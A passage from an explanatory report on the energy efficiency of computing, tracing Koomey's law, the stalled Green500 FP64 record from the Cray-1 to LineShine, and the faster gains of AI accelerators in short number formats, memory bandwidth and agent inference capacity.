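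The savings can be large because the last bit of speed takes so much energy. For a simple 90-nanometer circuit, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. After correcting for differences in manufacturing technology, they also found that commercial processors of the previous 20 years differed by more than a factor of ten in energy per operation.

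This works only if a program has enough independent work to fill all the cores. Moving data to and from the extra cores also takes some energy, though usually not much. Graphics suits the approach very well, and GPUs like the iPhone 17's take it to an extreme.

### The trend after 2000

The 2011 paper did not examine the years after 2000 separately. Koomey later did so in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. Data from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fit the same trend almost exactly. At this rate, efficiency rises 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 83-fold at the old rate.

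The slowdown is visible in the machines listed in the 2009 version. Median efficiency rose from 1.0 × 10¹⁴ computations per kilowatt-hour for the eight computers from 2001 to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ for the eleven from 2008 and 2009, a doubling every 2.4 years. The slowdown had little effect on the long-run average because that average comes from a straight line through 63 years of data, in which efficiency rose by a factor of trillions, and a few low points at the end barely move the line. The 2.4-year rate also fits the hardware, since efficiency doubles every two or three years if energy per switch halves that often.

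If efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards, it would have risen 31 million-fold between the Cray-1 and the iPhone 17. The GPU comparison gave 149 million at peak, or about 37 million after correcting for the GPU's shorter numbers. The close match between 31 and 37 million is partly luck, because the Cray-1 was well above the trend line for its year.

### Efficiency in typical use

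In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD estimated that a typical computer runs at its peak only 1% to 2% of the time. Its electricity use depends mostly on the power it draws while idle, so they argued that peak efficiency had become the wrong measure for laptops and many servers.

A hypothetical laptop draws 30 watts at full load 1% of the time and 5 watts the rest of the time, for an average of 5.25 watts. If engineers cut the idle power to 1 watt, the average falls to 1.29 watts, about a quarter as much, with no change in the energy per operation. They can do this by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, which ends the switching there, or by disconnecting those parts from the power supply, which also ends the leakage.

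Koomey and Naffziger define typical-use efficiency as a computer's maximum speed divided by its average power over a year, both relative to a base year. For AMD's notebook chips, it doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. For servers, they used the power draw at 10% load as the average and found that typical-use efficiency doubled every 1.7 years from 2009 to 2016, while efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years.

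The measure divides speed at full load by power at light load, so a faster chip scores better even if its owner never uses the additional speed. Koomey and Naffziger assume that people use a constant share of a computer's capacity, and therefore do more computing on faster machines. This is doubtful for somebody who mostly writes letters. Koomey and Naffziger say that only the trend is meaningful, not the absolute values. AMD supplied the notebook data.

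They expected the gains to fade because, once idle power reaches zero, the only way to improve further is to use less energy per operation. In the laptop example, average power would then be 0.3 watts, all from the 1% of the time at full load.

Efficiency gains in servers seem to have faltered even earlier. In *16 Years of SPEC Power*, Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues (2024) analyzed 676 results from a benchmark that runs business transactions at loads from 100% down to idle. In 2006, an idle server drew 70.1% as much power as a fully loaded one. That share had fallen to 15.7% by 2017, but by 2024 it had risen to 25.7%. Koomey and Naffziger's server data end in 2016, just before the reversal, so their projection that efficiency would double every 1.5 years through 2020 was probably too optimistic for servers.

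Tröpgen and colleagues found no clear cause for the rise in idle power. They suspect that chips with many cores are harder to keep in a sleep state because each core wakes up for its own background tasks. Idle power rose mainly on Intel's chips and fell slightly on AMD's.

Efficiency across all load levels improved throughout, but the average power draw per processor at full load also rose, from 119 watts in results up to 2010 to 303 watts in those since 2022. The benchmark uses mostly integer arithmetic, and the researchers warn against applying its trends to floating-point work. In one comparison, an AMD server was 2.1 times as fast as an Intel server on this test but only 1.5 times as fast on a floating-point test.

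### Estimates since 2024

Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, revisited Koomey's law using supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 and found that the highest efficiency doubled every 2.29 years. The University of Granada presented this as slower than Koomey's law had forecast. It is slower than the law's 1.57-year average, but slightly faster than the 2.6 years Koomey found after 2000. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the highest supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 to 65.39 GFLOP/s per watt between late 2013 and 2023, doubling about every 2.6 years.

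Energy efficiency has improved faster in AI accelerators, at least when calculated from the chips' rated power and peak speed. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that energy per FP16 operation fell by about 31% a year from 2016 to 2024 by that measure.

| Machines | Years | Measure | Doubling time (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds | 1946–2009 | Computations, full load | 1.57 | 83-fold |
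| Computers of all kinds | after 2000 | Computations, full load | 2.6 | 14-fold |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | Transactions, full load | 2.9 | 11-fold |
| Servers | 2009–2016 | Typical use | 1.7 | 59-fold |
| AMD notebook chips | 2008–2016 | Typical use | 1.7 | 59-fold |
| Most efficient supercomputers | 2008–2023 | FP64, Linpack | 2.29 | 21-fold |
| AI accelerators | 2016–2024 | FP16, peak and rated power | 1.9 | 41-fold |

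The full-load rows apply to a computer that calculates around the clock, because it has no idle time in which to save energy.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives the 1.57-year doubling as Koomey's law and attributes its flattening to chips approaching a minimum energy per operation. That minimum may matter now, but it cannot explain why the slowdown began around 2000, when a computation used thousands of times as much energy as a FLOP does on today's best chips. The voltage limit better explains the slowdown in those years.

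## The fastest supercomputers

The Cray-1's modern counterpart is LineShine, which took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in November.

### From the Cray-1 to LineShine

| | Cray-1, 1976 | LineShine, 2026 | Ratio | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 160 MFLOP/s | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 33.7 | 1.5 years |
| Energy efficiency | 1,391 FLOP per joule | 52.07 billion FLOP per joule | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 25.2 | 2.0 years |
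| Power | 115 kW | 42,220 kW | 367 | 8.5 | 5.9 years |

The efficiency and power ratios multiply to give the speed ratio:

3.74 × 10⁷ × 367 ≈ 1.37 × 10¹⁰

Three quarters of the doublings in speed therefore came from efficiency, and the rest came from higher power use. Phone designers cut power instead. The iPhone 17's GPU performs about 207 billion FLOP per joule at peak, four times LineShine's figure, but in FP32. With FP64 emulated in software, it would reach perhaps a fifth of LineShine's figure.

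The table divides LineShine's HPL score by the Cray-1's peak speed. This has little effect on the ratios because LineShine reaches 80% of its peak on HPL. Comparing the two peaks makes LineShine 17 billion times as fast and 47 million times as efficient. The Cray-1S reached 76 MFLOP/s on its best run with 300 unknowns, and compared with that score, LineShine is 29 billion times as fast and 79 million times as efficient. The power figures are fairly comparable, since both leave out the cooling plant.

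LineShine has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, running at 1.55 GHz. Its peak speed works out to 128 FP64 operations per core per cycle, compared with two for the Cray-1. Its clock is 19 times as fast as the Cray-1's, and the remaining factor of 880 million in peak speed comes from parallelism. One LineShine processor peaks at about 60 trillion FLOP/s, or 377,000 times the Cray-1's peak. Each processor's share of the machine's power, including memory and network, is about 930 watts.

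### How the TOP500 and Green500 work

Operators run HPL on their own machines and submit the speed they reach (Rmax) alongside the calculated peak (Rpeak). *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* notes that entry is voluntary and reports finding almost no independent checks on the scores. Some owners stay out for political or commercial reasons. "Fastest" therefore means the fastest machine entered, and LineShine ranked first the first time it appeared on the list.

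The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by HPL speed per watt, which slightly favors small installations. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the most efficient system, KAIROS in Toulouse, at 3.05 petaFLOP/s, which placed it around 445th of 500 for speed in June. The Green500 excludes machines too slow for the TOP500, however efficient they are.

Operators can also leave out the power figure. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranks seventh for speed, has no power figure and so has no Green500 rank. Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, considers the efficiency data reliable only from around 2009, when the Green500 was new. Before that list existed, operators probably had little reason to measure power during a Linpack run.

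A system's listed speed, power and efficiency still do not always agree. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed 46 kilowatts gives about 66 GFLOP/s per watt, but its official efficiency is 73.28. For Capella in Dresden, the same division gives 54, against an official 68. The most likely reason is that the efficiency figure comes from a separate run at power-saving settings. The figures for LineShine, El Capitan and JUPITER Booster do agree, so the table above is unaffected, but readers cannot safely combine listed speed with listed efficiency for systems at the top of the Green500.

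### The trend since 2009

In a 2019 analysis, Koomey, Zachary Schmidt and AMD's Sam Naffziger counted each supercomputer once, in the year it started operation. Machines can stay on the list for years, so counting them every time would have mixed old technology with new. From 2009 to 2019, efficiency doubled every 2.1 years for the fastest machine, the fastest tenth of the list, and the list as a whole. The fit became much looser as they included more machines.

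Over the same decade, the speed of the fastest machine doubled every 2.3 years, compared with about every year from 2002 to 2009. Speed grew slightly more slowly than efficiency, so the power of the leading machine must have stayed roughly flat along the trend, and practically all of the growth in speed came from efficiency.

This changed after 2022, as the machines that have led the list since 2020 show. The figures are from the June 2026 list, and some operators have improved their scores since their machines first appeared on it.

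| Machine | First led the list | HPL speed (petaFLOP/s) | Power (MW) | Efficiency (GFLOP/s per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, Japan | 2020 | 442 | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| Frontier, US | 2022 | 1,353 | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| El Capitan, US | 2024 | 1,809 | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| LineShine, China | 2026 | 2,198 | 42.2 | 52.1 |

Frontier is three times as fast as Fugaku and draws 18% less power. LineShine is 62% faster than Frontier but draws 72% more power, so it is slightly less energy-efficient.

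Frontier was slightly less efficient when it was new. *Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (Moutinho, Pezzutto et al., 2022) estimates the energy per bit operation of the leading supercomputers for comparison with a proposed adding circuit. Its figure for Frontier is about 20% higher than for Frontier TDS, a small test system of the same design that was then the most efficient supercomputer. This puts Frontier at about 52 GFLOP/s per watt in mid-2022, the same as LineShine four years later.

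The efficiency record has barely moved either. Frontier TDS held it in June 2022 with 62.7 GFLOP/s per watt, and Henri held it in 2023 with 65.4. According to TOP500 (2025), the German system JEDI led with 72.73 in both November 2024 and June 2025. KAIROS took over in November 2025 with 73.28 and still led a year later.

The efficiency record rose by 17% from June 2022 to November 2026, almost four and a half years. At that pace it would take about 20 years to double. The record would have reached about 270 gigaflops per watt if it had grown at Koomey's rate. Frontier TDS still ranked 20th in June 2026. Progress looks even slower if efficiency is calculated as listed speed divided by listed power, which puts KAIROS only about 1% ahead of Henri.

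Speed has also fallen behind its old trend. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, estimated from the list's history that the biggest machine should have reached a peak of perhaps 8 exaFLOP/s in FP64 by then. El Capitan, the leader at the time, had a peak of 2.8 exaFLOP/s.

### Why the record has stalled

Chip makers now put most of their effort into the short number formats that AI uses. The ten most efficient machines on the June Green500 all use NVIDIA's H100 or GH200 or AMD's MI300A, chips from 2022 and 2023. One machine in the top 100 of the ranking published by TOP500 (2026) uses NVIDIA's newer B200. That machine, at Taiwan's national computing center, delivers 31.5 GFLOP/s per watt, compared with 36.8 for a machine at the same center that uses the older-generation H200.

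That pair alone is weak evidence because the two machines have different host processors and very different sizes. H200 systems elsewhere range up to 58.3, so the way a center builds and tunes its system changes the score by more than the gap between these two. Still, the B200 machine scores below every H200 machine in the top 100, even though its small size should have helped. Its chip also has a lower FP64 peak than the H200.

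Buyers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. South Korea's Hanggang, the most powerful newcomer of November 2026, uses the three-year-old GH200, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Its owners may have ordered it long before, or found newer chips too expensive, but an FP64 user in 2026 lost little efficiency by choosing the GH200.

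LineShine's processors are new and have no separate low-precision accelerators, so they should suit FP64 well, but they are no more efficient than Frontier's were in 2022. American export controls, which limit China's access to the most advanced chip manufacturing, may have held LineShine back. If so, it is a poor test of what the most advanced factories could do with a new FP64 design.

The AI boom has also drawn hardware away from scientific computing. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November list were new, the fewest in the list's history. Total HPL speed grew by 4.4% in six months, down from 25% in the previous six, when LineShine alone supplied well over half of the increase. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes TOP500 blaming a shift of growth toward "AI factories", and adds that memory and other components have become hard to buy.

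A shortage of chips explains why the largest machines are missing from the list better than it explains the efficiency record. A machine needed 2.857 petaFLOP/s to enter the November list, which takes fewer than a hundred B200s at the 34.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Dongarra and colleagues measured. AI companies and chip makers own far more chips than that, and any of them could enter a small system. If the newest chips were much more efficient on HPL, somebody would probably have shown it by now. The AI boom affects the record more through chip design, because it determines which number formats get chip area.

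The older, physical explanation is the end of Dennard scaling, when voltages stopped falling along with transistor size, but this cannot account for the near-stop that began in 2022. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the slowdown in TOP500 growth from 2008 to this limit, yet supercomputer efficiency still doubled every 2.1 years through the following decade. Even at the slower rate that Koomey found for computers in general after 2000, a doubling every 2.6 years, the record would have tripled since 2022.

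Part of the progress before 2022 came from a one-time switch to GPUs, which do more arithmetic per joule than ordinary processors. According to the French analysis of the lists, the spread of GPUs led to a burst of efficiency gains after 2019. LineShine is now the only one of the 100 most efficient machines without them, so the leaders have nothing more to gain from switching. Physics and the completed switch to GPUs would both have slowed the trend, but the neglect of FP64 best explains why it almost stopped, since efficiency in the AI formats kept rising quickly on the same companies' chips.

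### HPCG

HPCG solves a system of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, as happens when each point of a simulated grid interacts only with its neighbors. The program stores the nonzero coefficients and their positions. For each one, a processor typically fetches 8 bytes for the number and 4 for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is at least 6 bytes per FLOP, far more than HPL needs.

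At that rate, each of LineShine's processors must be moving nearly 3 trillion bytes per second for the machine to reach its 22 petaFLOP/s, which is 1% of its HPL score. A processor would need to move about 360 trillion bytes per second to reach its peak speed on such a program.

The table shows each machine's score on three tests divided by the power it drew on HPL, because operators do not report power for the other two. Machines probably draw less power on HPCG, since much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle, so the figures in the HPCG column are probably a little too low.

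| Machine | HPL (GFLOP/s per watt) | HPCG (GFLOP/s per watt) | HPL-MxP (GFLOP/s per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 52.1 | 0.52 | 188 |
| El Capitan | 60.9 | 0.59 | 563 |
| Frontier | 55.0 | 0.57 | 463 |
| Aurora | 26.2 | 0.14 | 300 |
| JUPITER Booster | 63.3 | no score | 502 |
| Fugaku | 14.8 | 0.54 | 67 |

LineShine is 3.5 times as energy-efficient as Fugaku on HPL, but the two are about equally efficient on HPCG. For programs limited by memory, the leading machines of 2026 thus do hardly any more work per joule than Fugaku, the leader of 2020. Fugaku's processors have fast memory in the same package, and it reaches 3.6% of its HPL speed on HPCG.

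Nobody can run HPCG on a Cray-1 now, but its average speed on the Livermore Loops, 11.9 MFLOP/s, can represent its speed on ordinary code. Compared with that, LineShine running HPCG is 1.8 billion times as fast and 5 million times as efficient, which means efficiency doubled every 2.2 years over 50 years instead of every 2.0. The 5 million is only a rough guide, because the two tests have little in common except that both stress memory more than HPL does.

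### Mixed precision and the Lux machine

In HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of Linpack, the computer first does the elimination in low precision to get a rough answer. It then calculates in FP64 how far that answer is from satisfying the original equations, uses the finished elimination to work out a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer is as accurate as HPL's FP64 solution.

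The corrections add little computation. For ten million unknowns, the elimination takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations and each round of correction about 4 × 10¹⁴, less than a millionth as many. The score is the number of operations a pure FP64 solution would have needed, divided by the running time. LineShine's 7.92 exaFLOP/s is therefore the speed an FP64 machine would have needed to finish in the same time.

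The machines rank differently on this test. El Capitan is 18% slower than LineShine on HPL, but here it reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s, more than twice LineShine's score. JUPITER Booster ties with LineShine while using little more than a third of the power. LineShine is only 3.6 times as fast with the shorter formats because it has no low-precision accelerators.

CHIE-4, a B200 machine at the Japanese company SoftBank, has the largest gain, 24.4-fold. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine with H200 chips, is 7% faster than CHIE-4 on HPL, but CHIE-4 is 39% faster on HPL-MxP. This fits the idea that NVIDIA's recent improvements went into short formats.

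Lux, which entered the November list in 14th place, shows how much a machine's speed can depend on the choice of floating-point format. It has a little over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips and is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, whose computing facility, the OLCF, also runs Frontier. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux as built mainly for AI research.

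| Lux | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Compared with the Cray-1's peak |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, FP64, measured | 0.221 | 1.4 billion times |
| Peak, FP64 | 0.317 | 2.0 billion times |
| Peak, FP8 | 20 | 125 billion times |
| Peak, FP4 | 40 | 250 billion times |

The FP4 peak is 126 times the FP64 peak. If the machine drew the same power in both formats, its calculated efficiency would also be 126 times higher in FP4. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible bit patterns. The OLCF gives the FP4 figure for inference, or running trained AI models, and the FP64 figure for modeling and simulation.

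Only the FP64 rows are comparable with LineShine's HPL result. LineShine is ten times as fast as Lux on HPL, but comparing its 2.2 exaFLOP/s with Lux's 40, which is not an FP64 figure, would make Lux look 18 times as fast.

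## AI accelerators

Lux's chips are accelerators, processors designed mainly for the large matrix multiplications inside neural networks. Accelerators' energy efficiency has kept improving in short number formats, while the Green500's FP64 record has stalled. At peak speed and rated power, NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 performs 71 billion FP16 operations per joule and its B200 of 2024 performs 2.25 trillion, 32 times as many.

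### Where the energy goes

Mark Horowitz of Stanford University also listed the approximate energy used by basic operations on a chip in his 2014 paper that traced the fall in supply voltages. The values are for 45-nanometer manufacturing at 0.9 volts.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Add two FP16 numbers | 0.4 |
| Add two FP32 numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
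| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two FP32 numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte cache | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from main memory | 1,300–2,600 |
| Carry out one add instruction, start to finish | about 70 |

An FP32 multiplication and addition together use 4.6 picojoules. A simple processor uses about 70 picojoules per instruction, including 25 to read the instruction from its cache and 6 to access the registers that hold the operands. Control circuitry uses most of the rest. Accessing main memory uses far more energy because bits travel off the chip over longer wires, which have more capacitance to charge.

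In an FP32 version of the y + t·x loop from the old Linpack test, arithmetic accounts for only 0.1% to 0.2% of the energy. Each element requires two loads and a store, or 96 bits of memory traffic, which use roughly 2,000 to 3,900 picojoules. Five instructions add about 350 picojoules, and the arithmetic uses 4.6.

An accelerator saves the most energy by spreading each instruction and each memory access over many operations. Shorter numbers also save energy wherever data is processed or moved. By Horowitz's figures, an FP16 multiply-add uses a third as much energy as an FP32 one, and moving FP16 operands uses half as much as moving FP32 ones. Multiplying two 8-bit integers and adding the product to a 32-bit total uses 0.3 picojoules, a fifteenth of the energy of an FP32 multiply-add.

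All the energies in Horowitz's 2014 table have since fallen. At peak speed and rated power, the B200 uses 0.44 picojoules per FP16 operation, including the energy used by its memory, compared with 0.75 in the table for the arithmetic alone.

### Matrix units

NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, with the V100 in 2017. Each one multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the product to a third in a single step. Each of the product's 16 entries takes four multiply-adds, so the step performs 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP.

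Done one at a time, 64 multiply-adds would read 192 numbers from the registers and write 64 back. The matrix unit reads 48 and writes 16 because it uses each number four times. If an instruction still took 70 picojoules, spreading that energy over 128 FLOP would bring it down to about half a picojoule per FLOP. GPUs already applied each instruction to 32 sets of numbers before 2017, so much of the new saving probably came from fewer register reads and writes and from packing the multipliers closely together. Later units are wider, and the H100's can do 512 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle.

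Dongarra and colleagues list speeds for the H200 that let us separate the effect of the matrix units from that of the shorter format. The chip's ordinary units peak at 67 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) in FP32 and 134 in FP16, so halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Its matrix units reach 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, 7.4 times the speed of the ordinary units in the same format.

The B200's matrix units reach 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16, but its ordinary units reach 80 TFLOP/s, 40% less than the H200's. A program that cannot use matrix multiplication would therefore run slower on the B200, unless it was limited by memory.

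The matrix units are now fast enough to outperform the FP64 hardware even on FP64 calculations. In preliminary tests, Dongarra's group split FP64 numbers into 8-bit integer pieces and ran HPL on a B200's integer matrix units. The emulated version reached 68.4 TFLOP/s, against 34.5 for the chip's FP64 units, and was 1.7 times as energy-efficient. TOP500 bans emulated FP64, so this speed cannot appear on its list.

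### From the P100 to Blackwell

The table covers five generations of NVIDIA's main data-center chip. Efficiency is peak speed divided by rated power, which includes the chip and the memory in its package but not the rest of the server.

| Chip | Year | Process (nanometers) | Rated power (W) | FP32, ordinary units (TFLOP/s) | Best FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | FP16 efficiency (billion FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
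| P100 | 2016 | 16 | 300 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 71 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 | 300 | 15.7 | 125 | 417 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 | 400 | 19.5 | 312 | 780 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 | 700 | 67 | 989 | 1,410 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 | 1,000 | 80 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

From the P100 to the B200, FP16 speed rose 106-fold in eight years. Rated power rose 3.3-fold, so efficiency rose 32-fold, doubling every 1.6 years. Much of the efficiency gain came in the first year. The V100 was 5.9 times as efficient as the P100 at the same rated power, because its ordinary units were about 1.5 times as fast as the P100's and its matrix units were four times as fast as its ordinary units. From the V100 to the B200, efficiency rose 5.4-fold in seven years, doubling only every 2.9 years.

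Tests of real programs broadly support the slower rate. Dongarra and colleagues solved a system of 32,000 equations with a mixed-precision method like HPL-MxP's, using FP16 and FP64. The V100 achieved 173 billion FLOP/s per watt, the A100 262 and the H200 529. Efficiency therefore tripled from the V100 to the H200, while peak FP16 speed per rated watt rose 3.4-fold. Most of the researchers work for NVIDIA, but they measured a slightly smaller gain than its specifications imply.

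The ordinary units became only 2.3 times as efficient in FP32 between the P100 and the B200, partly because of a design choice. The L40, a graphics-oriented NVIDIA card from the same manufacturing generation as the H100, reaches 302 billion FP32 operations per joule, compared with 96 billion for the H100's ordinary units.

The newest chips improve mainly in the shortest floating-point formats. The GB300, rated at 1,400 watts, is the version of NVIDIA's 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip that comes in racks of 72 with NVIDIA's own CPUs.

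| Format | H100 (trillion FLOP per joule) | B200 (trillion FLOP per joule) | GB300 (trillion FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| FP4 | not supported | 9.0 | 10.7 |

At rated power, the GB300 is less efficient than the B200 in FP16 and FP8 but 19% more efficient in FP4. The next platform, Vera Rubin, peaks at 50,000 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. If the chip drew 2,000 watts, that would be 25 trillion FLOP per joule. That peak is NVIDIA's figure for inference and relies on compressing the data, so it may not be comparable with the GB300's 15,000 TFLOP/s.

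### Shorter numbers and other gains

Energy efficiency rose 127-fold from the P100 in FP16 to the B200 in FP4. Shortening the numbers from 16 to 4 bits gave a factor of four, and introducing matrix units gave another four. The remaining factor of about eight came from other changes, including smaller transistors, wider matrix units and the larger share of the chip that these units occupy. A model that needs FP16 throughout doesn't benefit from the shorter numbers, so its gain is only about 32-fold.

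Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, that the speed of a single NVIDIA chip at running neural networks had risen 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as matrix multiplication, 2.5 to manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero.

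Dally's figure is for speed, and rated power tripled over the same period, from 235 watts for the K20X of 2012 to 700 watts for the H100. The sparsity gain applies only to networks in which half the parameters are set to zero in a regular pattern, and few large models are built that way. Without that gain, energy efficiency, measured as speed per watt of rated power, rose about 170-fold.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing may also be too low. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, 11 times as many as a K20X, and its wide matrix units could not have fit on the older chip. Part of the factor of 12.5 for instructions therefore depended on better manufacturing. Dally has an interest in stressing design, since NVIDIA's suppliers own the factories, but his general picture is plausible. Smaller transistors have saved less energy since voltages stopped falling with transistor size, and the B200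 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 in FP16 even though both use nearly the same manufacturing process.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2023 that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips grew about 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimated a doubling time of 2 years.

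The 2023 estimate uses FP32 speeds without matrix units for 43 chips released from 2010 onward. The 2024 estimate uses the FP16 speed of matrix units and covers only leading chips, such as the H100 at 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt and Meta's MTIA at up to 2.1 trillion. Over ten years, the first rate gives a tenfold gain and the second a 29-fold gain. Such a gap can arise because FP16 speed has grown faster than FP32 speed. Among NVIDIA's chips, the P100 was twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32, the H100 15 times and the B200 28 times.

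The choice of starting chip matters just as much, as the P100 and V100 show. The 1.9-year doubling time in *To Store or To Regenerate?* is also measured from 2016, before matrix units became common. The switch to matrix units can only happen once, so a rate that includes it describes the past decade better than the next one.

A November 2026 update, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), reports that energy efficiency grows roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year would double efficiency every 2.1 years. A doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to 29% a year. The update's example fits the slower rate, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, and a 2.9-fold gain in four years is a doubling every 2.6 years. The 2.7-year figure may come from Epoch's 2023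 study, which gave the same doubling time for GPUs in general.

| Estimate | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32, 43 machine-learning chips | 26% | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | FP16 with matrix units, leading chips | 40% | 2 |
| P100 to B200 | FP16, best units | 54% | 1.6 |
| V100 to B200 | FP16, matrix units | 27% | 2.9 |
| A100 to B200 | FP16, matrix units | 30% | 2.6 |
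| AI supercomputers | Whole systems | 34% | 2.4 |

The last row is an estimate by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim (2025), reported in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. For chips that already have matrix units, the best estimate seems to be a doubling every two and a half to three years in the same number format. A faster rate requires either a new kind of unit or a shorter format.

All the chip figures use peak speeds and rated power from manufacturers' datasheets, the main source for Epoch AI's database of more than 180 accelerators. A chip rated for much more power than it draws looks less efficient than it is.

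### Memory bandwidth

Epoch's 2023 study also found that memory bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. At these rates, bandwidth grows fivefold in a decade and speed grows twentyfold. The gap is wider for NVIDIA's FP16 matrix units. The table shows how many operations a program must do on each 16-bit number it fetches from memory to keep those units busy.

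| Chip | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | FLOP needed per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 0.73 | 21.2 | 58 |
| V100 | 0.9 | 125 | 278 |
| A100 | 2.0 | 312 | 312 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 989 | 412 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 2,250 | 563 |

Accelerators depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. Thousands of short wires connect the stacks to the processor, so each bit travels only a few millimeters. HBM uses very roughly 4 picojoules per bit, compared with 20 to 40 for ordinary main memory in Horowitz's table. At that rate, a B200 reading from memory at full speed would use about 250 of its 1,000 watts to move data.

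Training suits these chips fairly well because, like processing a prompt on a phone, it involves multiplying large matrices. Epoch's 2023 study put utilization in training at 20% to 70% of peak, compared with 5% to 20% for common supercomputer programs. Peak speed is therefore a reasonable first guide to a chip's training speed, within a factor of two or so, if its memory and network connections are not too unusual.

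It is a much poorer guide to inference, where memory limits text generation just as it does on a phone. Suppose an H200 runs a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, which take up 70 of the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory. Reading them all to generate one token takes 15 milliseconds at 4.8 trillion bytes per second, while the matrix units need only 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

A chatbot company can get around this by generating the next token for 200 users at once. The chip then uses each parameter it reads in 200 multiply-adds, so the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the text for each new token. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, a 2,000-token conversation needs 0.2 gigabytes, and 200 of them fit in the chip's memory.

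### Serving AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as editing code and running tests, so their sessions get very long. At 262,000 tokens, a session in the example would need 26 gigabytes of cache, and the H200 would have room for only two. Each pass would take 25 milliseconds to read 122 gigabytes of parameters and cache, but the matrix units would work for only about 0.2 milliseconds and sit idle more than 99% of the time. In real systems they are idle less because operators compress the cache and split models across many chips.

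More than 85% of the tokens that agents process on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. That figure covers only one platform, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory or disks.

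Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index to compare chips on this kind of work. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). The world's capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of peak speed rose by a factor of about 1.8.

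An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The capacity index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Under these assumptions, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the B200, B300 and their rack versions) provide 73% of the world's agent capacity but 50% of its peak speed.

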